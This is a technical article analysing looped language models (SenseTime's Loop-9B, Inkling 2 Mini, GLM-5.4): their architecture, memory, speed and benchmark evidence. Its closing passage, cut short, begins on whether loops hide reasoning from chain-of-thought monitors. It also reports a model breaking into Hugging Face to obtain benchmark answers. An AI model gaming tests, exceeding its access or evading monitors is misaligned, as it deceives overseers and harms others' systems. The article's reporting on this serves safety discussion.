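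Research on other looped models has had mixed results. McLeish and colleagues found that converted models beat their originals at maths when both were given the same additional computation. But Gao, Chen and colleagues report in *Loop the Loopies!* that when a developer has *N* times as much computation for training from scratch, multiplying the parameters by *N* usually works better than looping the model *N* times. Their own looped mixture-of-experts models are an exception, and substantially outperform ordinary models trained with the same computation.

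SenseTime's choice of two passes looks right for everyday use. Moving from two to four would increase the computation per token by 79% and the KV cache by 86%. Scores would rise by about one point on two tests, while on the other two, four passes score lower than three. SenseTime says it stopped at two for efficiency.

### What SenseTime says the model does badly

SenseTime lists three weaknesses, which it attributes to the model's size and the short development time. Loop-9B can misunderstand or overlook requirements when it has many tools, complicated tool definitions or several conditions to meet at once. It performs inconsistently on coding and general agent tasks, but it can often correct its mistakes by taking more steps. Web pages with complex 3D scenes and a lot of movement may need two or three rounds of repair.

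The first weakness could matter a good deal in an office, where a company's assistant might have access to a calendar, email, several databases and an expenses system, each with its own rules about what a request must contain. The model could do much worse with 50 tools than on a benchmark with a small, tidy set.

Instability is easy to underestimate because errors compound over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time and any uncorrected error ruins the result. It would finish only 36% of 50-step tasks (0.98⁵⁰). If it noticed and repaired half of its errors, it would finish 61%. Correcting mistakes therefore helps a lot, but each repair takes tokens and time, and the wait could be long on a slow machine.

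It is also hard to judge consistency from an average score. Loop-9B completes about 60% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench. It might solve the same 60% every time, or it might have a 60% chance on every task. In the first case, about 60% of tasks would succeed three times in a row, and a user would soon learn which jobs to give it. In the second case, only about 21% would. SenseTime's complaint about instability suggests that the model is at least partly like the second case. SenseTime could show how much by publishing how often the model passes the same task in repeated runs.

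The examples in the announcement are web pages that Loop-9B built inside Codex and Hermes, two programs that let a model edit files and run commands. Each page took between one and four exchanges with a user. For one page, a site for an invented exhibition of experimental typography, the first request left the design to the model, but the second specified a three-stage transition between chapters, including the order of movements and a total length of 1.5 to 2 seconds. The finished page may well be good, but a good part of its design came from the person who wrote the second request. SenseTime presumably also chose the examples for their quality, so they show what the model can do with help but are little evidence of how well it usually performs.

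### Larger models and a variable number of passes

SenseTime plans to use the loop in larger models and to release updates more often. Testing a larger model would show whether the loop still helps as models grow. The memory saving would also be more valuable. If the loop block kept the same share of the weights, an ordinary model with the same sequence of layers would need roughly 60% more memory for its weights at any size. For a model of 100 billion parameters, that could require another expensive graphics card or two.

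SenseTime's other plan, Dynamic Loop, would let the model choose the number of passes based on how hard the input is. SenseTime argues that different tasks need different depths, since scores peaked at three passes on two of its tests and at four on two others. That evidence is weak because the differences between three and four passes could easily be chance, and a peak for a whole test doesn't show that the individual questions in it need different depths.

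A better argument for varying the number of passes by token is that it need not increase total computation. Each extra pass takes the same amount, so a model that gave half its tokens one pass and the other half three would use exactly as much as one that gave every token two. If the tokens given one pass were commas and predictable word endings, the model would lose almost nothing on them and gain depth where it could help. The halting method of 2018 and the router that Bae and colleagues used are both based on this idea, but models that work this way have proved hard to train.

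Loop-9B's attention would also complicate stopping some tokens after one pass. On the second pass, the full-attention layers use the keys and values that earlier tokens produced on their second pass. A comma that had stopped after one pass would have no second-pass keys and values. The designers would have to substitute its first-pass ones or let later tokens skip it, and train the model to work with that choice. The linear-attention layers have the same problem in another form, because each token normally updates the layers' running summary on every pass.

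## Running the model on ordinary hardware and Chinese chips

The keys and values from the second pass also take up memory, which limits how long a text Loop-9B can process on a given graphics card. But looping reduces the memory needed for weights by 10.4 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 2.6 GB at 4 bits, compared with an ordinary model that has 56 different layers.

Loop-9B's 4-bit weights take up about 4.9 GB, roughly the same as any nine-billion-parameter model's. SenseTime credits the loop for this small size in *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版*, but the loop saves memory only if it lets the model replace a larger one. A 27-billion-parameter model needs at least 13.5 GB for its weights at 4 bits, nearly three times as much as Loop-9B.

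SenseTime also gives the minimum memory for running the 4-bit model with texts of different lengths. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

| Text length in tokens | With an 8-bit KV cache | With a 4-bit KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | about 10 GiB | about 9 GiB |
| 128K | about 12 GiB | about 10 GiB |
| 256K | about 15 GiB | about 12 GiB |

With an 8-bit cache, Loop-9B can thus process 128K tokens in slightly less memory than the 27-billion-parameter model needs for its weights alone. Local Model Watch's *「SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B-GGUF」ロボット操作向けビジョン言語モデル* (2026) recommends a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory for a SenseTime robot-control model of the same size. The site recommends at least 8 GB for Loop-9B.

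SenseTime says these savings could bring 27B-level performance to chips with little memory. However, the release text includes no test scores for 4-bit weights with a compressed cache, so it is unknown how much of that performance remains when the model runs in 10 GiB.

### One cache or two

The memory table makes it possible to work out whether each pass has its own cache. Full attention runs 14 times per token, and each run produces a key and a value for each of the four KV heads. If a head handles 256 numbers, as in Qwen3.5-9B, separate caches would need

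2 × 4 × 256 × 14 = 28,672 numbers per token

At 8 bits each, that is 28 KiB per token, or 7 GiB for 256K tokens. If the two passes shared one cache, only the eight stored full-attention layers would count, and the total would be 4 GiB. The two possibilities predict different growth as the text gets longer:

| Extra memory from 64K to 256K tokens | 8-bit cache | 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | 5.25 GiB | 2.6 GiB |
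| One shared cache | 3 GiB | 1.5 GiB |
| SenseTime's figures | about 5 GiB | about 3 GiB |

Because SenseTime rounds to whole GiB, the true growth could be from 4 to 6 GiB with an 8-bit cache and from 2 to 4 GiB with a 4-bit one. The growth of a shared cache falls outside both ranges. Separate caches fit both, and adding them to a fixed 8.25 GiB gives 10.0, 11.8 and 15.3 GiB at 8 bits and 9.1, 10.0 and 11.8 GiB at 4 bits, which round to all six of SenseTime's figures. No fixed amount reproduces all six figures with a shared cache.

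Loop-9B therefore very probably keeps a separate cache for each pass. This is an inference, since other memory could also grow with the text, but it can be checked in SenseTime's published code.

The weights account for about 4.6 of the fixed 8.25 GiB. SenseTime doesn't explain the rest, but it presumably includes working space and the software. The linear-attention layers add very little, and their summaries don't grow as the text gets longer. If these layers have the same dimensions as those of Qwen3.5-9B, the summaries take 84 MiB at 32 bits per number, as much as the 8-bit cache of about 3,000 tokens.

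SenseTime's table stops at 256K tokens, half the advertised maximum. By the same calculation, 512K tokens would take about 22 GiB with an 8-bit cache, which would barely fit on a 24 GB card, and about 15 GiB with a 4-bit cache.

A company serving many people needs a cache for each conversation but only one copy of the weights. Ten conversations of 64K tokens would need 17.5 GiB of 8-bit cache, compared with 10 GiB for the same model without the loop. An ordinary model could also reach 14 billion parameters by having wider layers rather than more layers. With 32 layers and the same KV heads, it would need 2.6 GB more than Loop-9B for its 4-bit weights but 12 KiB less cache per token. Once the conversations on a machine total more than about 211,000 tokens, or just over three conversations of 64K, Loop-9B would need more memory overall than the wider model.

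Sharing a cache between the passes would avoid this overhead. Ouro performed almost as well when it kept only the last pass's entries, but Nanbeige's developers found that sharing reduced the benefit of looping. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which came out six days after Loop-9B, reuses the first pass's cache.

### How much time the second pass takes

A model processes many of a prompt's tokens at once. The chip can fetch a weight from memory and use it for all of them, so arithmetic usually limits the speed. The loop makes prompt processing take the full 1.75 times as long, because the output head scores only the last token and adds very little time. A prompt that took 20 seconds without the loop would take about 35 with it.

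Writing is different because the model produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to move nearly all the weights from its main memory to its processing units, and this normally takes longer than the arithmetic. The second pass through the loop block can't reuse the weights fetched for the first, because the block takes up 2.6 GB even at 4 bits, while the fast memory next to the processing units holds only tens of megabytes. By the time layer 4 runs again, other layers have overwritten its weights, so the chip must fetch them again.

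The loop therefore saves storage but not memory traffic. At 4 bits, the weights the chip reads for each token rise from 4.0 GB to 6.6 GB, a factor of 1.65. The chip also has to read the cache, which is larger too. The table shows the most tokens per second one user could get with an 8-bit cache on a card that reads 300 GB per second, roughly the speed of a cheaper gaming card.

| Text so far | Without the loop | With two passes |
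|---|---|---|
| Very short | 76 | 46 |
| 64K tokens | 60 | 36 |
| 256K tokens | 36 | 21 |

Real speeds would be lower. A 27-billion-parameter model could reach at most about 22 tokens per second on such a card, even with very short text, and its weights would not fit on most such cards. Loop-9B is about twice as fast as that model.

SenseTime published measured speeds in the model card for DFlash2, the small draft model that predicts tokens for Loop-9B to check, and Local Model Watch reproduces them. SenseTime has not published speeds for an unlooped model on the same hardware. For the measurements, SenseTime ran 3,030 fixed prompts on four Nvidia H800 chips, using 16-bit weights. The figures are total tokens per second across all requests.

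| Simultaneous requests | Loop-9B alone | With DFlash2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125.61 | 268.37 | 2.14× |
| 8 | 754.02 | 1,392.79 | 1.85× |
| 32 | 1,899.32 | 2,550.62 | 1.34× |

Loop-9B took about 8 milliseconds per token when handling one request on four H800s. Each H800 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so the four together should need only 2 milliseconds to read the 26 GB of weights. Communication between the chips is one likely cause of the remaining time, because chips that divide a model this way usually exchange results twice per layer run, or 112 times per token.

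The mHC calculations may also contribute to the delay. Their arithmetic is negligible, but starting any operation on a graphics chip takes a few microseconds. If the software started each of the 1,920 Sinkhorn rescalings separately, at 3 microseconds each, they would add nearly 6 milliseconds per token. Good software combines them into far fewer operations. SenseTime doesn't say how much of the delay comes from mHC.

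Most of these overheads grow with the number of layer runs, so a reasonable estimate is that generating text takes 1.65 to 1.75 times as long with the loop, plus any extra delay from mHC.

DFlash2 can more than make up for this. It has 967 million parameters in five layers and shares Loop-9B's embedding table and output head. In SenseTime's tests, it proposed five tokens at a time. Loop-9B then checked all five in one forward pass, fetching its weights once for the whole group. It kept the tokens before the first one it rejected. A speed-up of 2.14 means each round produced more than two tokens on average. The gain is smaller with 32 requests because the chip is already using each fetched weight for many tokens and has less arithmetic capacity to spare. An unlooped model could also use a draft model, so DFlash2 doesn't remove the loop's disadvantage in a like-for-like comparison.

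### Why ordinary software needs changes

Programs for running language models are usually written for models that run each stored layer once and have one residual stream, so developers have to adapt them for Loop-9B.

The cache is easy to get wrong because many programs index its entries by layer number. If layer 7's second-pass keys overwrote its first-pass keys, the next token's first pass would compare its query with the wrong keys. The answers would be worse, but the program might not report an error. The linear-attention layers need a separate summary for each pass for the same reason.

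SenseTime provides its own implementation for Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models. It tested the Preview with Transformers 5.18.0, PyTorch 2.11.0 and CUDA 13.0. To load the model, users have to turn on trust_remote_code, a setting that lets Python code from the model's download page run on their machine. A company with confidential data would be wise to inspect that code first, or run it in isolation.

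SenseTime gives instructions for serving many requests with LightLLM, including an example that uses four graphics chips. DFlash2 also runs in LightLLM, but as of 23 November its code had not yet been merged into the main version. Local Model Watch tells users to download a developer's branch in the meantime.

Local Model Watch also describes the official 4-bit version as running in LightLLM. This version uses AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization), which runs sample text through a model to find the weights that affect its output most, then rescales them so that rounding does less damage. A looped layer receives different hidden states on each pass, so the sample measurements should cover both passes. Any rounding error in the loop block also affects the result twice. Zeitoun and colleagues found that extra streams reduce this damage, which is encouraging for Loop-9B, but the model itself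 still needs to be tested.

The GGUF files are for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on personal computers, and for applications built on it, such as Ollama and LM Studio. Local Model Watch lists these options:

| Version | File size | Estimated memory | Suggested card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q5_K_M (about 5 bits) | 6.2 GB | 7.5 GB | 8 GB |
| Q8_0 (about 8 bits) | 9.1 GB | 11.0 GB | 12 GB |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 17.2 GB | 20.6 GB | 24 GB |

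The memory estimates add a flat 20% to the file size for the cache and everything else, which is about 1.2 GB for the smallest file. A 16-bit cache takes 56 KiB per token, so 1.2 GB would hold around 23,000 tokens if nothing else needed the space. An 8 GB card is suitable for ordinary conversations but not for the long documents in SenseTime's advertising, unless the user compresses the cache or moves part of the model to main memory. Layers 0 to 3 and 28 to 31 are the best ones to move first because they run only once per token, whereas moving a layer from the loop block would cause the delay twice.

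It isn't clear how well llama.cpp supports the model. Local Model Watch says the GGUF files run in all three programs as they are, but in its summary of the same article it mentions instructions for building a compatible llama.cpp, so the standard version may not have been enough at release. The program can run at least one other looped model, from Thinking Machines Lab. The llama.cpp developers published GGUF files for that model, according to Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026).

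There is even less evidence that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can run Loop-9B. SenseNova's page for the Preview shows instructions for vLLM, but Hugging Face generates such instructions automatically for many models. Local Model Watch found the architecture of DFlash2, the draft model, in the lists of models that llama.cpp and vLLM support, but that check didn't cover Loop-9B itself.

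### Support from Chinese chipmakers

More than ten Chinese chipmakers supported Loop-9B on the day of its release, according to Chen's *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The article names Biren, Cambricon, Hygon, Huawei, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and MetaX. Cambricon announced its support on the evening of 17 November. MetaX announced its support the same evening and said it was among the first to finish adapting the model, according to 第一财经's *沐曦股份完成日日新SenseNova Loop-9B模型Day 0适配* (2026).

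The industry calls this "Day 0" adaptation. A chip needs its own efficient version of every basic operation, such as matrix multiplication or attention, and engineers also have to arrange how the model uses memory and how several chips divide the work. Because Loop-9B's layers are so similar to Qwen3.5-9B's, the maker of a chip that already ran Qwen3.5-9B would mainly have had to add the loop, the separate caches and mHC.

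Chen presents the same-day support as a sign that chipmakers and model developers now work together earlier. The support is weak evidence of that, because the Preview had the same architecture and had been public since early November. A chipmaker could have done most of the work in the two weeks between the releases, without early access. The announcements by Cambricon and MetaX show that the model runs on their chips, but they include no speeds, context lengths or accuracy checks, so a customer would still have to find out how well it runs.

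Keeping a model running on a chip can take more effort than adapting it the first time. 新智元's *刚刚，寒武纪拿下PyTorch最高席位，与英伟达同桌* (2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers have long had to redo their changes whenever a major software framework was updated. Cambricon tries to avoid this by submitting its changes to the public version of PyTorch, the framework developers use to build most models, though reviewing a single change can take months. It has also worked with vLLM's developers on same-day support for models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5. Unusual architectures like Loop-9B's make this work harder because they add operations that few other models use.

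Chinese chipmakers have a particular interest in models that need little memory. US export controls restrict China's access to leading AI chips and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory those chips use. On 19 November, two days after Loop-9B's release, the US government also began requiring licences for certain transfers of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A strong model that fits in 10 or 12 GiB could make cheaper domestic chips more useful and give customers a choice of suppliers.

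The loop reduces how much a chip must store, but the chip still has to fetch the loop block's weights twice for every token. Loop-9B would therefore suit a chip with a small amount of fast memory. On a chip with slow memory, an ordinary nine-billion-parameter model would generate text about 1.65 times as fast, so the loop would have to improve the answers enough to justify the slower speed. Loop-9B would still need only about half the memory traffic of a 27-billion-parameter model, so it would be the better choice wherever the two perform equally well.

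Same-day support also covers only running the finished model. Training takes far more computing power and fast memory, and SenseTime doesn't identify in the release text the chips it used to train Loop-9B. It ran its speed tests on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and that the United States barred from sale there in October 2023. SenseTime has not published comparable measurements for any Chinese chip.

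## Late November 2026, looped models from Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai

Two more developers announced looped models within a week of Loop-9B. Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's American startup, released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November, and the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Like Loop-9B, both models make a fixed number of passes and leave their first and last layers outside the loop. They differ from it in most other respects, which helps show where SenseTime had alternatives.

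### Inkling 2 Mini: half the layers, three passes

Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers in four groups of six. The outer groups run once and the two middle groups run three times (Constantin, 2026, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*). Each token therefore passes through 48 layers (6 + 3 × 12 + 6), counting repeats, compared with 56 in Loop-9B.

Inkling is also a mixture-of-experts model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives its size as 26.4 billion parameters, with 3.4 billion active for each token, or 5.4 billion counting repeats. Each extra pass adds about a billion to the second count. The loop doubles the number of layer runs but raises computation by only 59%, because parts outside the loop, such as the output head, still run once. The hidden state changes between passes, so if the model chooses experts again each time, a layer can apply different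 weights on the second pass, unlike a layer in Loop-9B, which has only one set.

Inkling stores nearly three times as many parameters as Loop-9B but does only about 40% as much computation per token. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a machine that reads 614 GB per second could generate at most 57 tokens per second with Inkling, 23 with Loop-9B, and 11 with an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model, assuming 16-bit weights and counting repeated reads. But Inkling takes up about 20 GB in its normal format, four times as much as Loop-9B's 4-bit weights, so it suits a laptop with a large memory, while Loop-9B suits a graphics card with 8 or 12 GB. The lab's researchers ran Inkling on a 48 GB MacBook Pro during a flight and had it build a playable flight simulator without an internet connection.

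The loop saves more memory in a mixture-of-experts model because each repeated layer contains all the experts, including those a given token doesn't use. With 48 different layers, Inkling would have roughly 50 billion parameters and need nearly twice the memory.

Thinking Machines Lab trained most of Inkling's weights directly in a 4-bit format, so users don't lose accuracy by converting them later, as they may with Loop-9B. Compressing Inkling further changes some of its predictions. Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a guide to running the model at home, lists a 2-bit version of 8.5 GB that matches the full model's most likely next token 90.6% of the time, and a 4-bit version of 17.6 GB that matches it 98.0% of the time.

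Inkling has the same Apache 2.0 licence as Loop-9B and also accepts images. Its maximum context is a million tokens, about twice Loop-9B's. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026), Inkling comes with a small draft model to speed up text generation, as DFlash2 does for Loop-9B.

### What the extra passes contribute

The company reports that Inkling solved 48.2% of DeepSWE v1.1, a test of coding agents, more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. It scored 77.9% on a hard selection of 51 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, but with so few tasks, chance can easily shift a score by five or six points. Inkling led four competitors on 32 of 48 benchmarks, according to the launch post quoted in らぼまる's *Thinking Machines Lab、Inkling 2 Miniを公開* (2026). One of the four was Qwen3.8-27B, which SenseTime also chose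 for comparison.

Inkling, unlike Loop-9B, has also been tested independently. In Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), it scores 20 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the same as Qwen3.8-27B. Inkling wrote about 152,000 tokens per task, more than Qwen's 110,000, but used about 2.8 times less compute by the firm's estimate. Multiplying the published token counts by active parameters gives a ratio of 3.6, so the estimate probably includes something else. Each task took Inkling 9 minutes and cost $0.59, compared with 38 minutes and $3.53 for Qwen. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Luna scored 28 at $0.15 per task, so Inkling is cheap only compared with other models that users can download.

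Thinking Machines Lab says the loop lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. Inkling's output was 38% longer than Qwen's, but this doesn't disprove the claim, because the two models differ in much more than the loop.

A research model that the lab released at the same time allows a closer look. It has the same number of layers and parameters as Inkling, but users can change the number of passes. Local Model Watch reproduces the scores from its model card, in per cent:

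| Test | Task | Research model, 1 pass | Research model, 3 passes | Research model, 5 passes | Inkling 2 Mini, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding as an agent | 0.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 56.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| BrowseComp | Search the web for obscure facts | 29.4 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| JobBench | Knowledge work | 22.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 49.6 |
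| MMMU-Pro | Answer questions about images | 63.6 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 74.9 |
| OmniDocBench | Read documents | 86.6 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 92.8 |

The one-pass scores exaggerate the benefit of looping. The lab trained these weights with up to five passes, so the last six layers learned to work mainly with hidden states that had been through the loop block several times. A model trained for a single pass would surely solve more than 0.7% of DeepSWE.

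Going from three passes to five raises computation per token by 37%. Five of the six scores change by less than two points, and the sixth, BrowseComp, rises by 5.3. SenseTime likewise saw only small gains on two tests when it went from two passes to four.

Here too, training matters at least as much as extra passes. With three passes each, Inkling beats the research model by 10 points on BrowseComp and loses to it by 14 on JobBench.

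Thinking Machines Lab reports that more passes raised the research model's scores on tests of long texts but not on four tests of knowledge, including AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified. Because the weights were the same throughout, this is good evidence that looping doesn't add knowledge. According to the company, Inkling compensates by searching the web. Loop-9B has only about a third as many parameters, so its users may also need to rely on search.

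The lab also trained a version of the model without a loop. According to Constantin, leaving out the loop saved 7.5% of the training cost, but this version then had to use 2.4 times as much compute as the looped one to answer equally well. If the unlooped model caught up by writing longer reasoning, it would need about 3.8 times as many tokens, since each token takes less compute (2.4 × 5.4 / 3.4). For a company that serves many users, this comparison is more useful than SenseTime's, which doesn't show how well an unlooped model could perform with the same compute.

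The small difference in training cost suggests the lab added the loop late. A loop that ran throughout training would have raised the cost by about 59%, while the reported difference fits one that ran for about a seventh of it, assuming the two versions were otherwise alike. Constantin also reports that the lab removed two-thirds of the experts during training, then retrained the smaller model on a trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model. Inkling's abilities therefore come partly from a larger model, just as Loop-9B's come partly from its base.

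### GLM-5.4: a conversion at 750 billion parameters

GLM-5.4 is about 80 times the size of Loop-9B, but its loop is proportionally smaller. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, describes 26 layers that run once, 28 that run twice (numbers 27 to 54, counting from 1) and another 24 that run once. The loop therefore increases the number of layer runs from 78 to 106, or by 36%, compared with 75% in Loop-9B.

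Like SenseTime, Z.ai converted a trained model. It continued training GLM-5's base model with the loop in place, to avoid the usual penalty for training a looped model from scratch. The conversion required three changes.

The first controls the size of the hidden states. When the second pass simply overwrote them, their numbers grew from pass to pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike any they had seen in training. Z.ai added a gate, a number computed for each token on each pass, which sets how much of the update the model keeps. If B(h) is the output of the loop block and g is between 0 and 1, a simple gate of this kind would be

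h ← h + g × (B(h) − h)

When the gate g is 1, the new state replaces the old one, and when g is 0, the state stays the same. Suppose the block makes every number in the hidden state 50% larger. Two passes with g = 1 would multiply each number by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. With g = 0.2 on the first pass and g = 1 on the second, they would multiply it by 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.65.

Z.ai reports that training led to much the same pattern, in which the first pass writes little and the second writes its full update. This probably also helps with the mismatch that affects converted models. If the first pass changes the hidden state only slightly, layer 27 gets nearly the same input on the second pass as it did before the conversion, and the rest of the model receives something close to what it learned to handle. The first pass writes more on harder tokens, but every token still makes both passes, so the gate saves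 no computation on easy ones.

Z.ai's gate acts once per pass and scales the whole block's contribution, whereas SenseTime's mHC acts at every step inside the block and limits only the growth from mixing. Neither company has published a comparison of the two methods, so it is unclear whether Loop-9B needed mHC, the more elaborate of the two.

### Reusing what the first pass stored

The second change is to the KV cache. Keeping a separate cache for each pass would double the cache of the 28 looped layers, which would increase the whole model's cache by 36% if all layers store the same amount. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reuses entries from the first pass's cache and stores its own keys and values only for the most recent 128 tokens. At the maximum context of a million tokens, this increases the looped layers' cache by about 0.01%.

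With an 8-bit cache and 256K tokens, the same method would cut the memory needed to run the 4-bit Loop-9B from about 15 GiB to 12. The loop would then add almost no memory per conversation.

Because of this saving, the second pass has only the first pass's keys and values for tokens more than 128 places back. If the model works out a partial result for a token during the second pass, the looped layers can't look it up once that token is more than 128 places back, although the 24 closing layers still can. The short window may be enough to avoid much of the loss that Nanbeige's developers saw when they shared a cache between passes, but Z.ai's results don't isolate the window's effect.

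SenseTime also had less to gain from sharing, because Loop-9B's linear-attention layers already keep its cache small.

The third change is to sparse attention, which the base model already used. The second pass reuses the first pass's selection of earlier tokens, which saves the work of selecting again, but it may need a token that the first pass left out. For example, a clause near the end of a contract might depend on a definition whose relevance becomes clear only halfway through the loop block. On the second pass, the layers at the start of the block couldn't attend to that definition unless they had already selected it on the first. Z.ai says reuse performs nearly as well as selecting again, so such cases are probably rare in its tests. SenseTime hopes to add sparse attention to its own looped models, and this method would be an obvious one to copy.

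### The 30-billion-parameter comparison

Z.ai's best evidence comes from a smaller model with the same architecture as the base of GLM-5.4. It compared looped and unlooped versions with 30 billion parameters each, and the looped one used about 10% more training compute. With thinking mode on, Maier reports these scores:

| Test | Task | Unlooped | Looped | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
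|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition maths | 19.17 | 30.42 | 11.25 | 14% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 47.58 | 56.26 | 8.68 | 17% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 40.33 | 47.67 | 7.34 | 12% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 71.65 | 75.05 | 3.40 | 12% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 50.20 | 53.47 | 3.27 | 7% |

The gain on AIME25 is by far the largest in points, which fits the idea that looping mainly helps with long chains of steps. But the unlooped model got most of AIME25 wrong, so it had more room to improve. The gains on the first four tests are much closer together when measured by the share of errors removed. Many MMLU-Pro questions require calculation or several steps of reasoning as well as knowledge, so the improvement there doesn't mean the looped model stores more facts.

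Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result. AIME25 has only 30 problems, but Z.ai probably gave each model eight attempts at every problem, since the scores match 46 and 73 correct answers out of 240. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so luck alone would very rarely produce a gain of 3.4 points. The IFBench result is less certain.

A 10% increase in training compute doesn't usually produce gains this large either. If the 30-billion-parameter model loops the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, each token in looped training takes up to 36% more compute, so a 10% increase in the total is consistent with looping for a little over a quarter of training. The comparison is therefore nearly matched in training compute, and it is much more informative than SenseTime's comparison with a one-pass baseline whose training history is unclear.

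Run-time compute is less evenly matched. The looped model wrote 2 to 15% fewer output tokens, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. With 36% more layer runs per token, it would still use roughly 16 to 33% more computation per answer. An unlooped model could use that extra computation to reason at greater length, and Z.ai's comparison doesn't show how much that would help. Z.ai thinks the output is shorter because some reasoning has moved from text into the loop. Maier finds this plausible but points out that other effects of the additional training could also have shortened it.

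The unlooped model's 19% on AIME25 is also low for late 2026. A second pass may fix easy mistakes that a stronger model might not make. Z.ai says it tested the loop at 1, 4, 30 and 750 billion parameters but published figures only for 30 billion. Scores for all four sizes would show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size.

### What Z.ai has published about the full model

By 27 November, Z.ai had released neither the weights of GLM-5.4 nor a table of its benchmark scores, but it claims the model is comparable to ones with two to three trillion parameters. Looping alone can't account for that. Even if a repeated layer were worth as much as a new one, and all layers were the same size, GLM-5.4 would have the equivalent of about 1.02 trillion parameters (750 billion × 106/78). The rest of the claimed advantage would have to come from better training or from choosing weak larger models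 for comparison.

The only published result for the full GLM-5.4 model is a chart comparing it with its predecessor, GLM-5.3. GLM-5.4 won 51.1% of comparisons, tied 25.7% and lost 23.1%. Z.ai doesn't give the tasks, their number or the method of judging. Even with those details, the result would be weak evidence about the loop, because GLM-5.4 could have beaten GLM-5.3 through further training alone. According to the model page *GLM-5.3*, all of that model's improvement over GLM-5.2, including a 50% gain on Z.ai's own coding benchmark, came from further training of the same base model.

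Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, accessed the model through Z.ai's coding subscription and asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, as he does with many new models. He found the drawings similar in quality to those of GLM-5.3. They reveal little about how the model performs on the long software projects for which Z.ai recommends the loop, but independent evidence is scarce.

Z.ai also admits that GLM-5.4 tends to reason for too long, which it calls "marathon thinking". In an early outside coding test that Maier cites, the model took about four times as long as a competitor at its highest effort setting. The 30-billion-parameter model gave shorter answers, but looped models evidently aren't always brief on long tasks.

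Z.ai plans to release the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening". It may be worried that people will use the model for hacking, since it reported that the cyber abilities of GLM-5.3 grew faster than expected. Once the weights are out, other researchers can measure the gates and test the cache. They will still need an unlooped model trained the same way to find out what the loop contributes.

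### How much of the model to loop

Loop-9B loops 75% of its layers, Inkling 50% and GLM-5.4 36%. SenseTime could have used a smaller loop block with the same amount of computation. If Loop-9B ran its middle 12 layers three times, it would make 10 + 3 × 12 + 10 = 56 layer runs, as many as it makes now. The opening and closing parts would then have ten layers each instead of four, which would leave more of the original model undisturbed, but the shared layers would have to work on three different passes instead of two.

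SenseTime's published experiment varied the number of passes but not the length of the loop block, so it doesn't show which arrangement is better. Saunshi and colleagues trained small models that did better at recall with a middle loop and better at maths when the whole stack was looped, which suggests a trade-off. Converted models may behave differently, and testing this on Loop-9B would require retraining it with a shorter block.

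The table compares the three designs. The dashes mark details of Inkling's loop that Artificial Analysis doesn't describe.

| | Loop-9B | Inkling 2 Mini | GLM-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | About 9 billion | 26.4 billion | About 750 billion |
| Layers looped | 24 of 32 (75%) | 12 of 24 (50%) | 28 of 78 (36%) |
| Passes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer runs per token | 56 | 48 | 106 |
| Control of activations | Two residual streams with mHC | – | A gate for each token and pass |
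| KV cache | Very probably separate for each pass | – | Second pass reuses the first's and adds a 128-token window |
| Origin of the weights | Conversion of a 9B model, most likely Qwen3.5-9B | The lab's own model, with two-thirds of its experts removed, then retrained | Conversion of Z.ai's GLM-5 base |
| Openness | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Weights promised but not released by 27 November |
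| Published evidence | Company tests, including one to four passes | Company tests, an unlooped comparison, a research model with variable passes and an independent index score | A company comparison at 30 billion parameters and a win-rate chart |

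## Do extra passes hide a model's reasoning? The dispute since September 2026

Looped models became a safety controversy two months before the Loop-9B Preview. At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released on 3 September. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the loop covers only part of the model. OpenAI researchers told critics that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. But OpenAI did not publish the architecture at release, and on 9 September Raschka considered a loop highly likely but unconfirmed.

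### Why safety researchers were alarmed

Companies supervise AI agents partly by having a person or a second model, called a monitor, read their chains of thought for signs that they are about to do something they shouldn't. Investigators also read them after something has gone wrong. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get the answers to a benchmark test. Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that the chains of thought were one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

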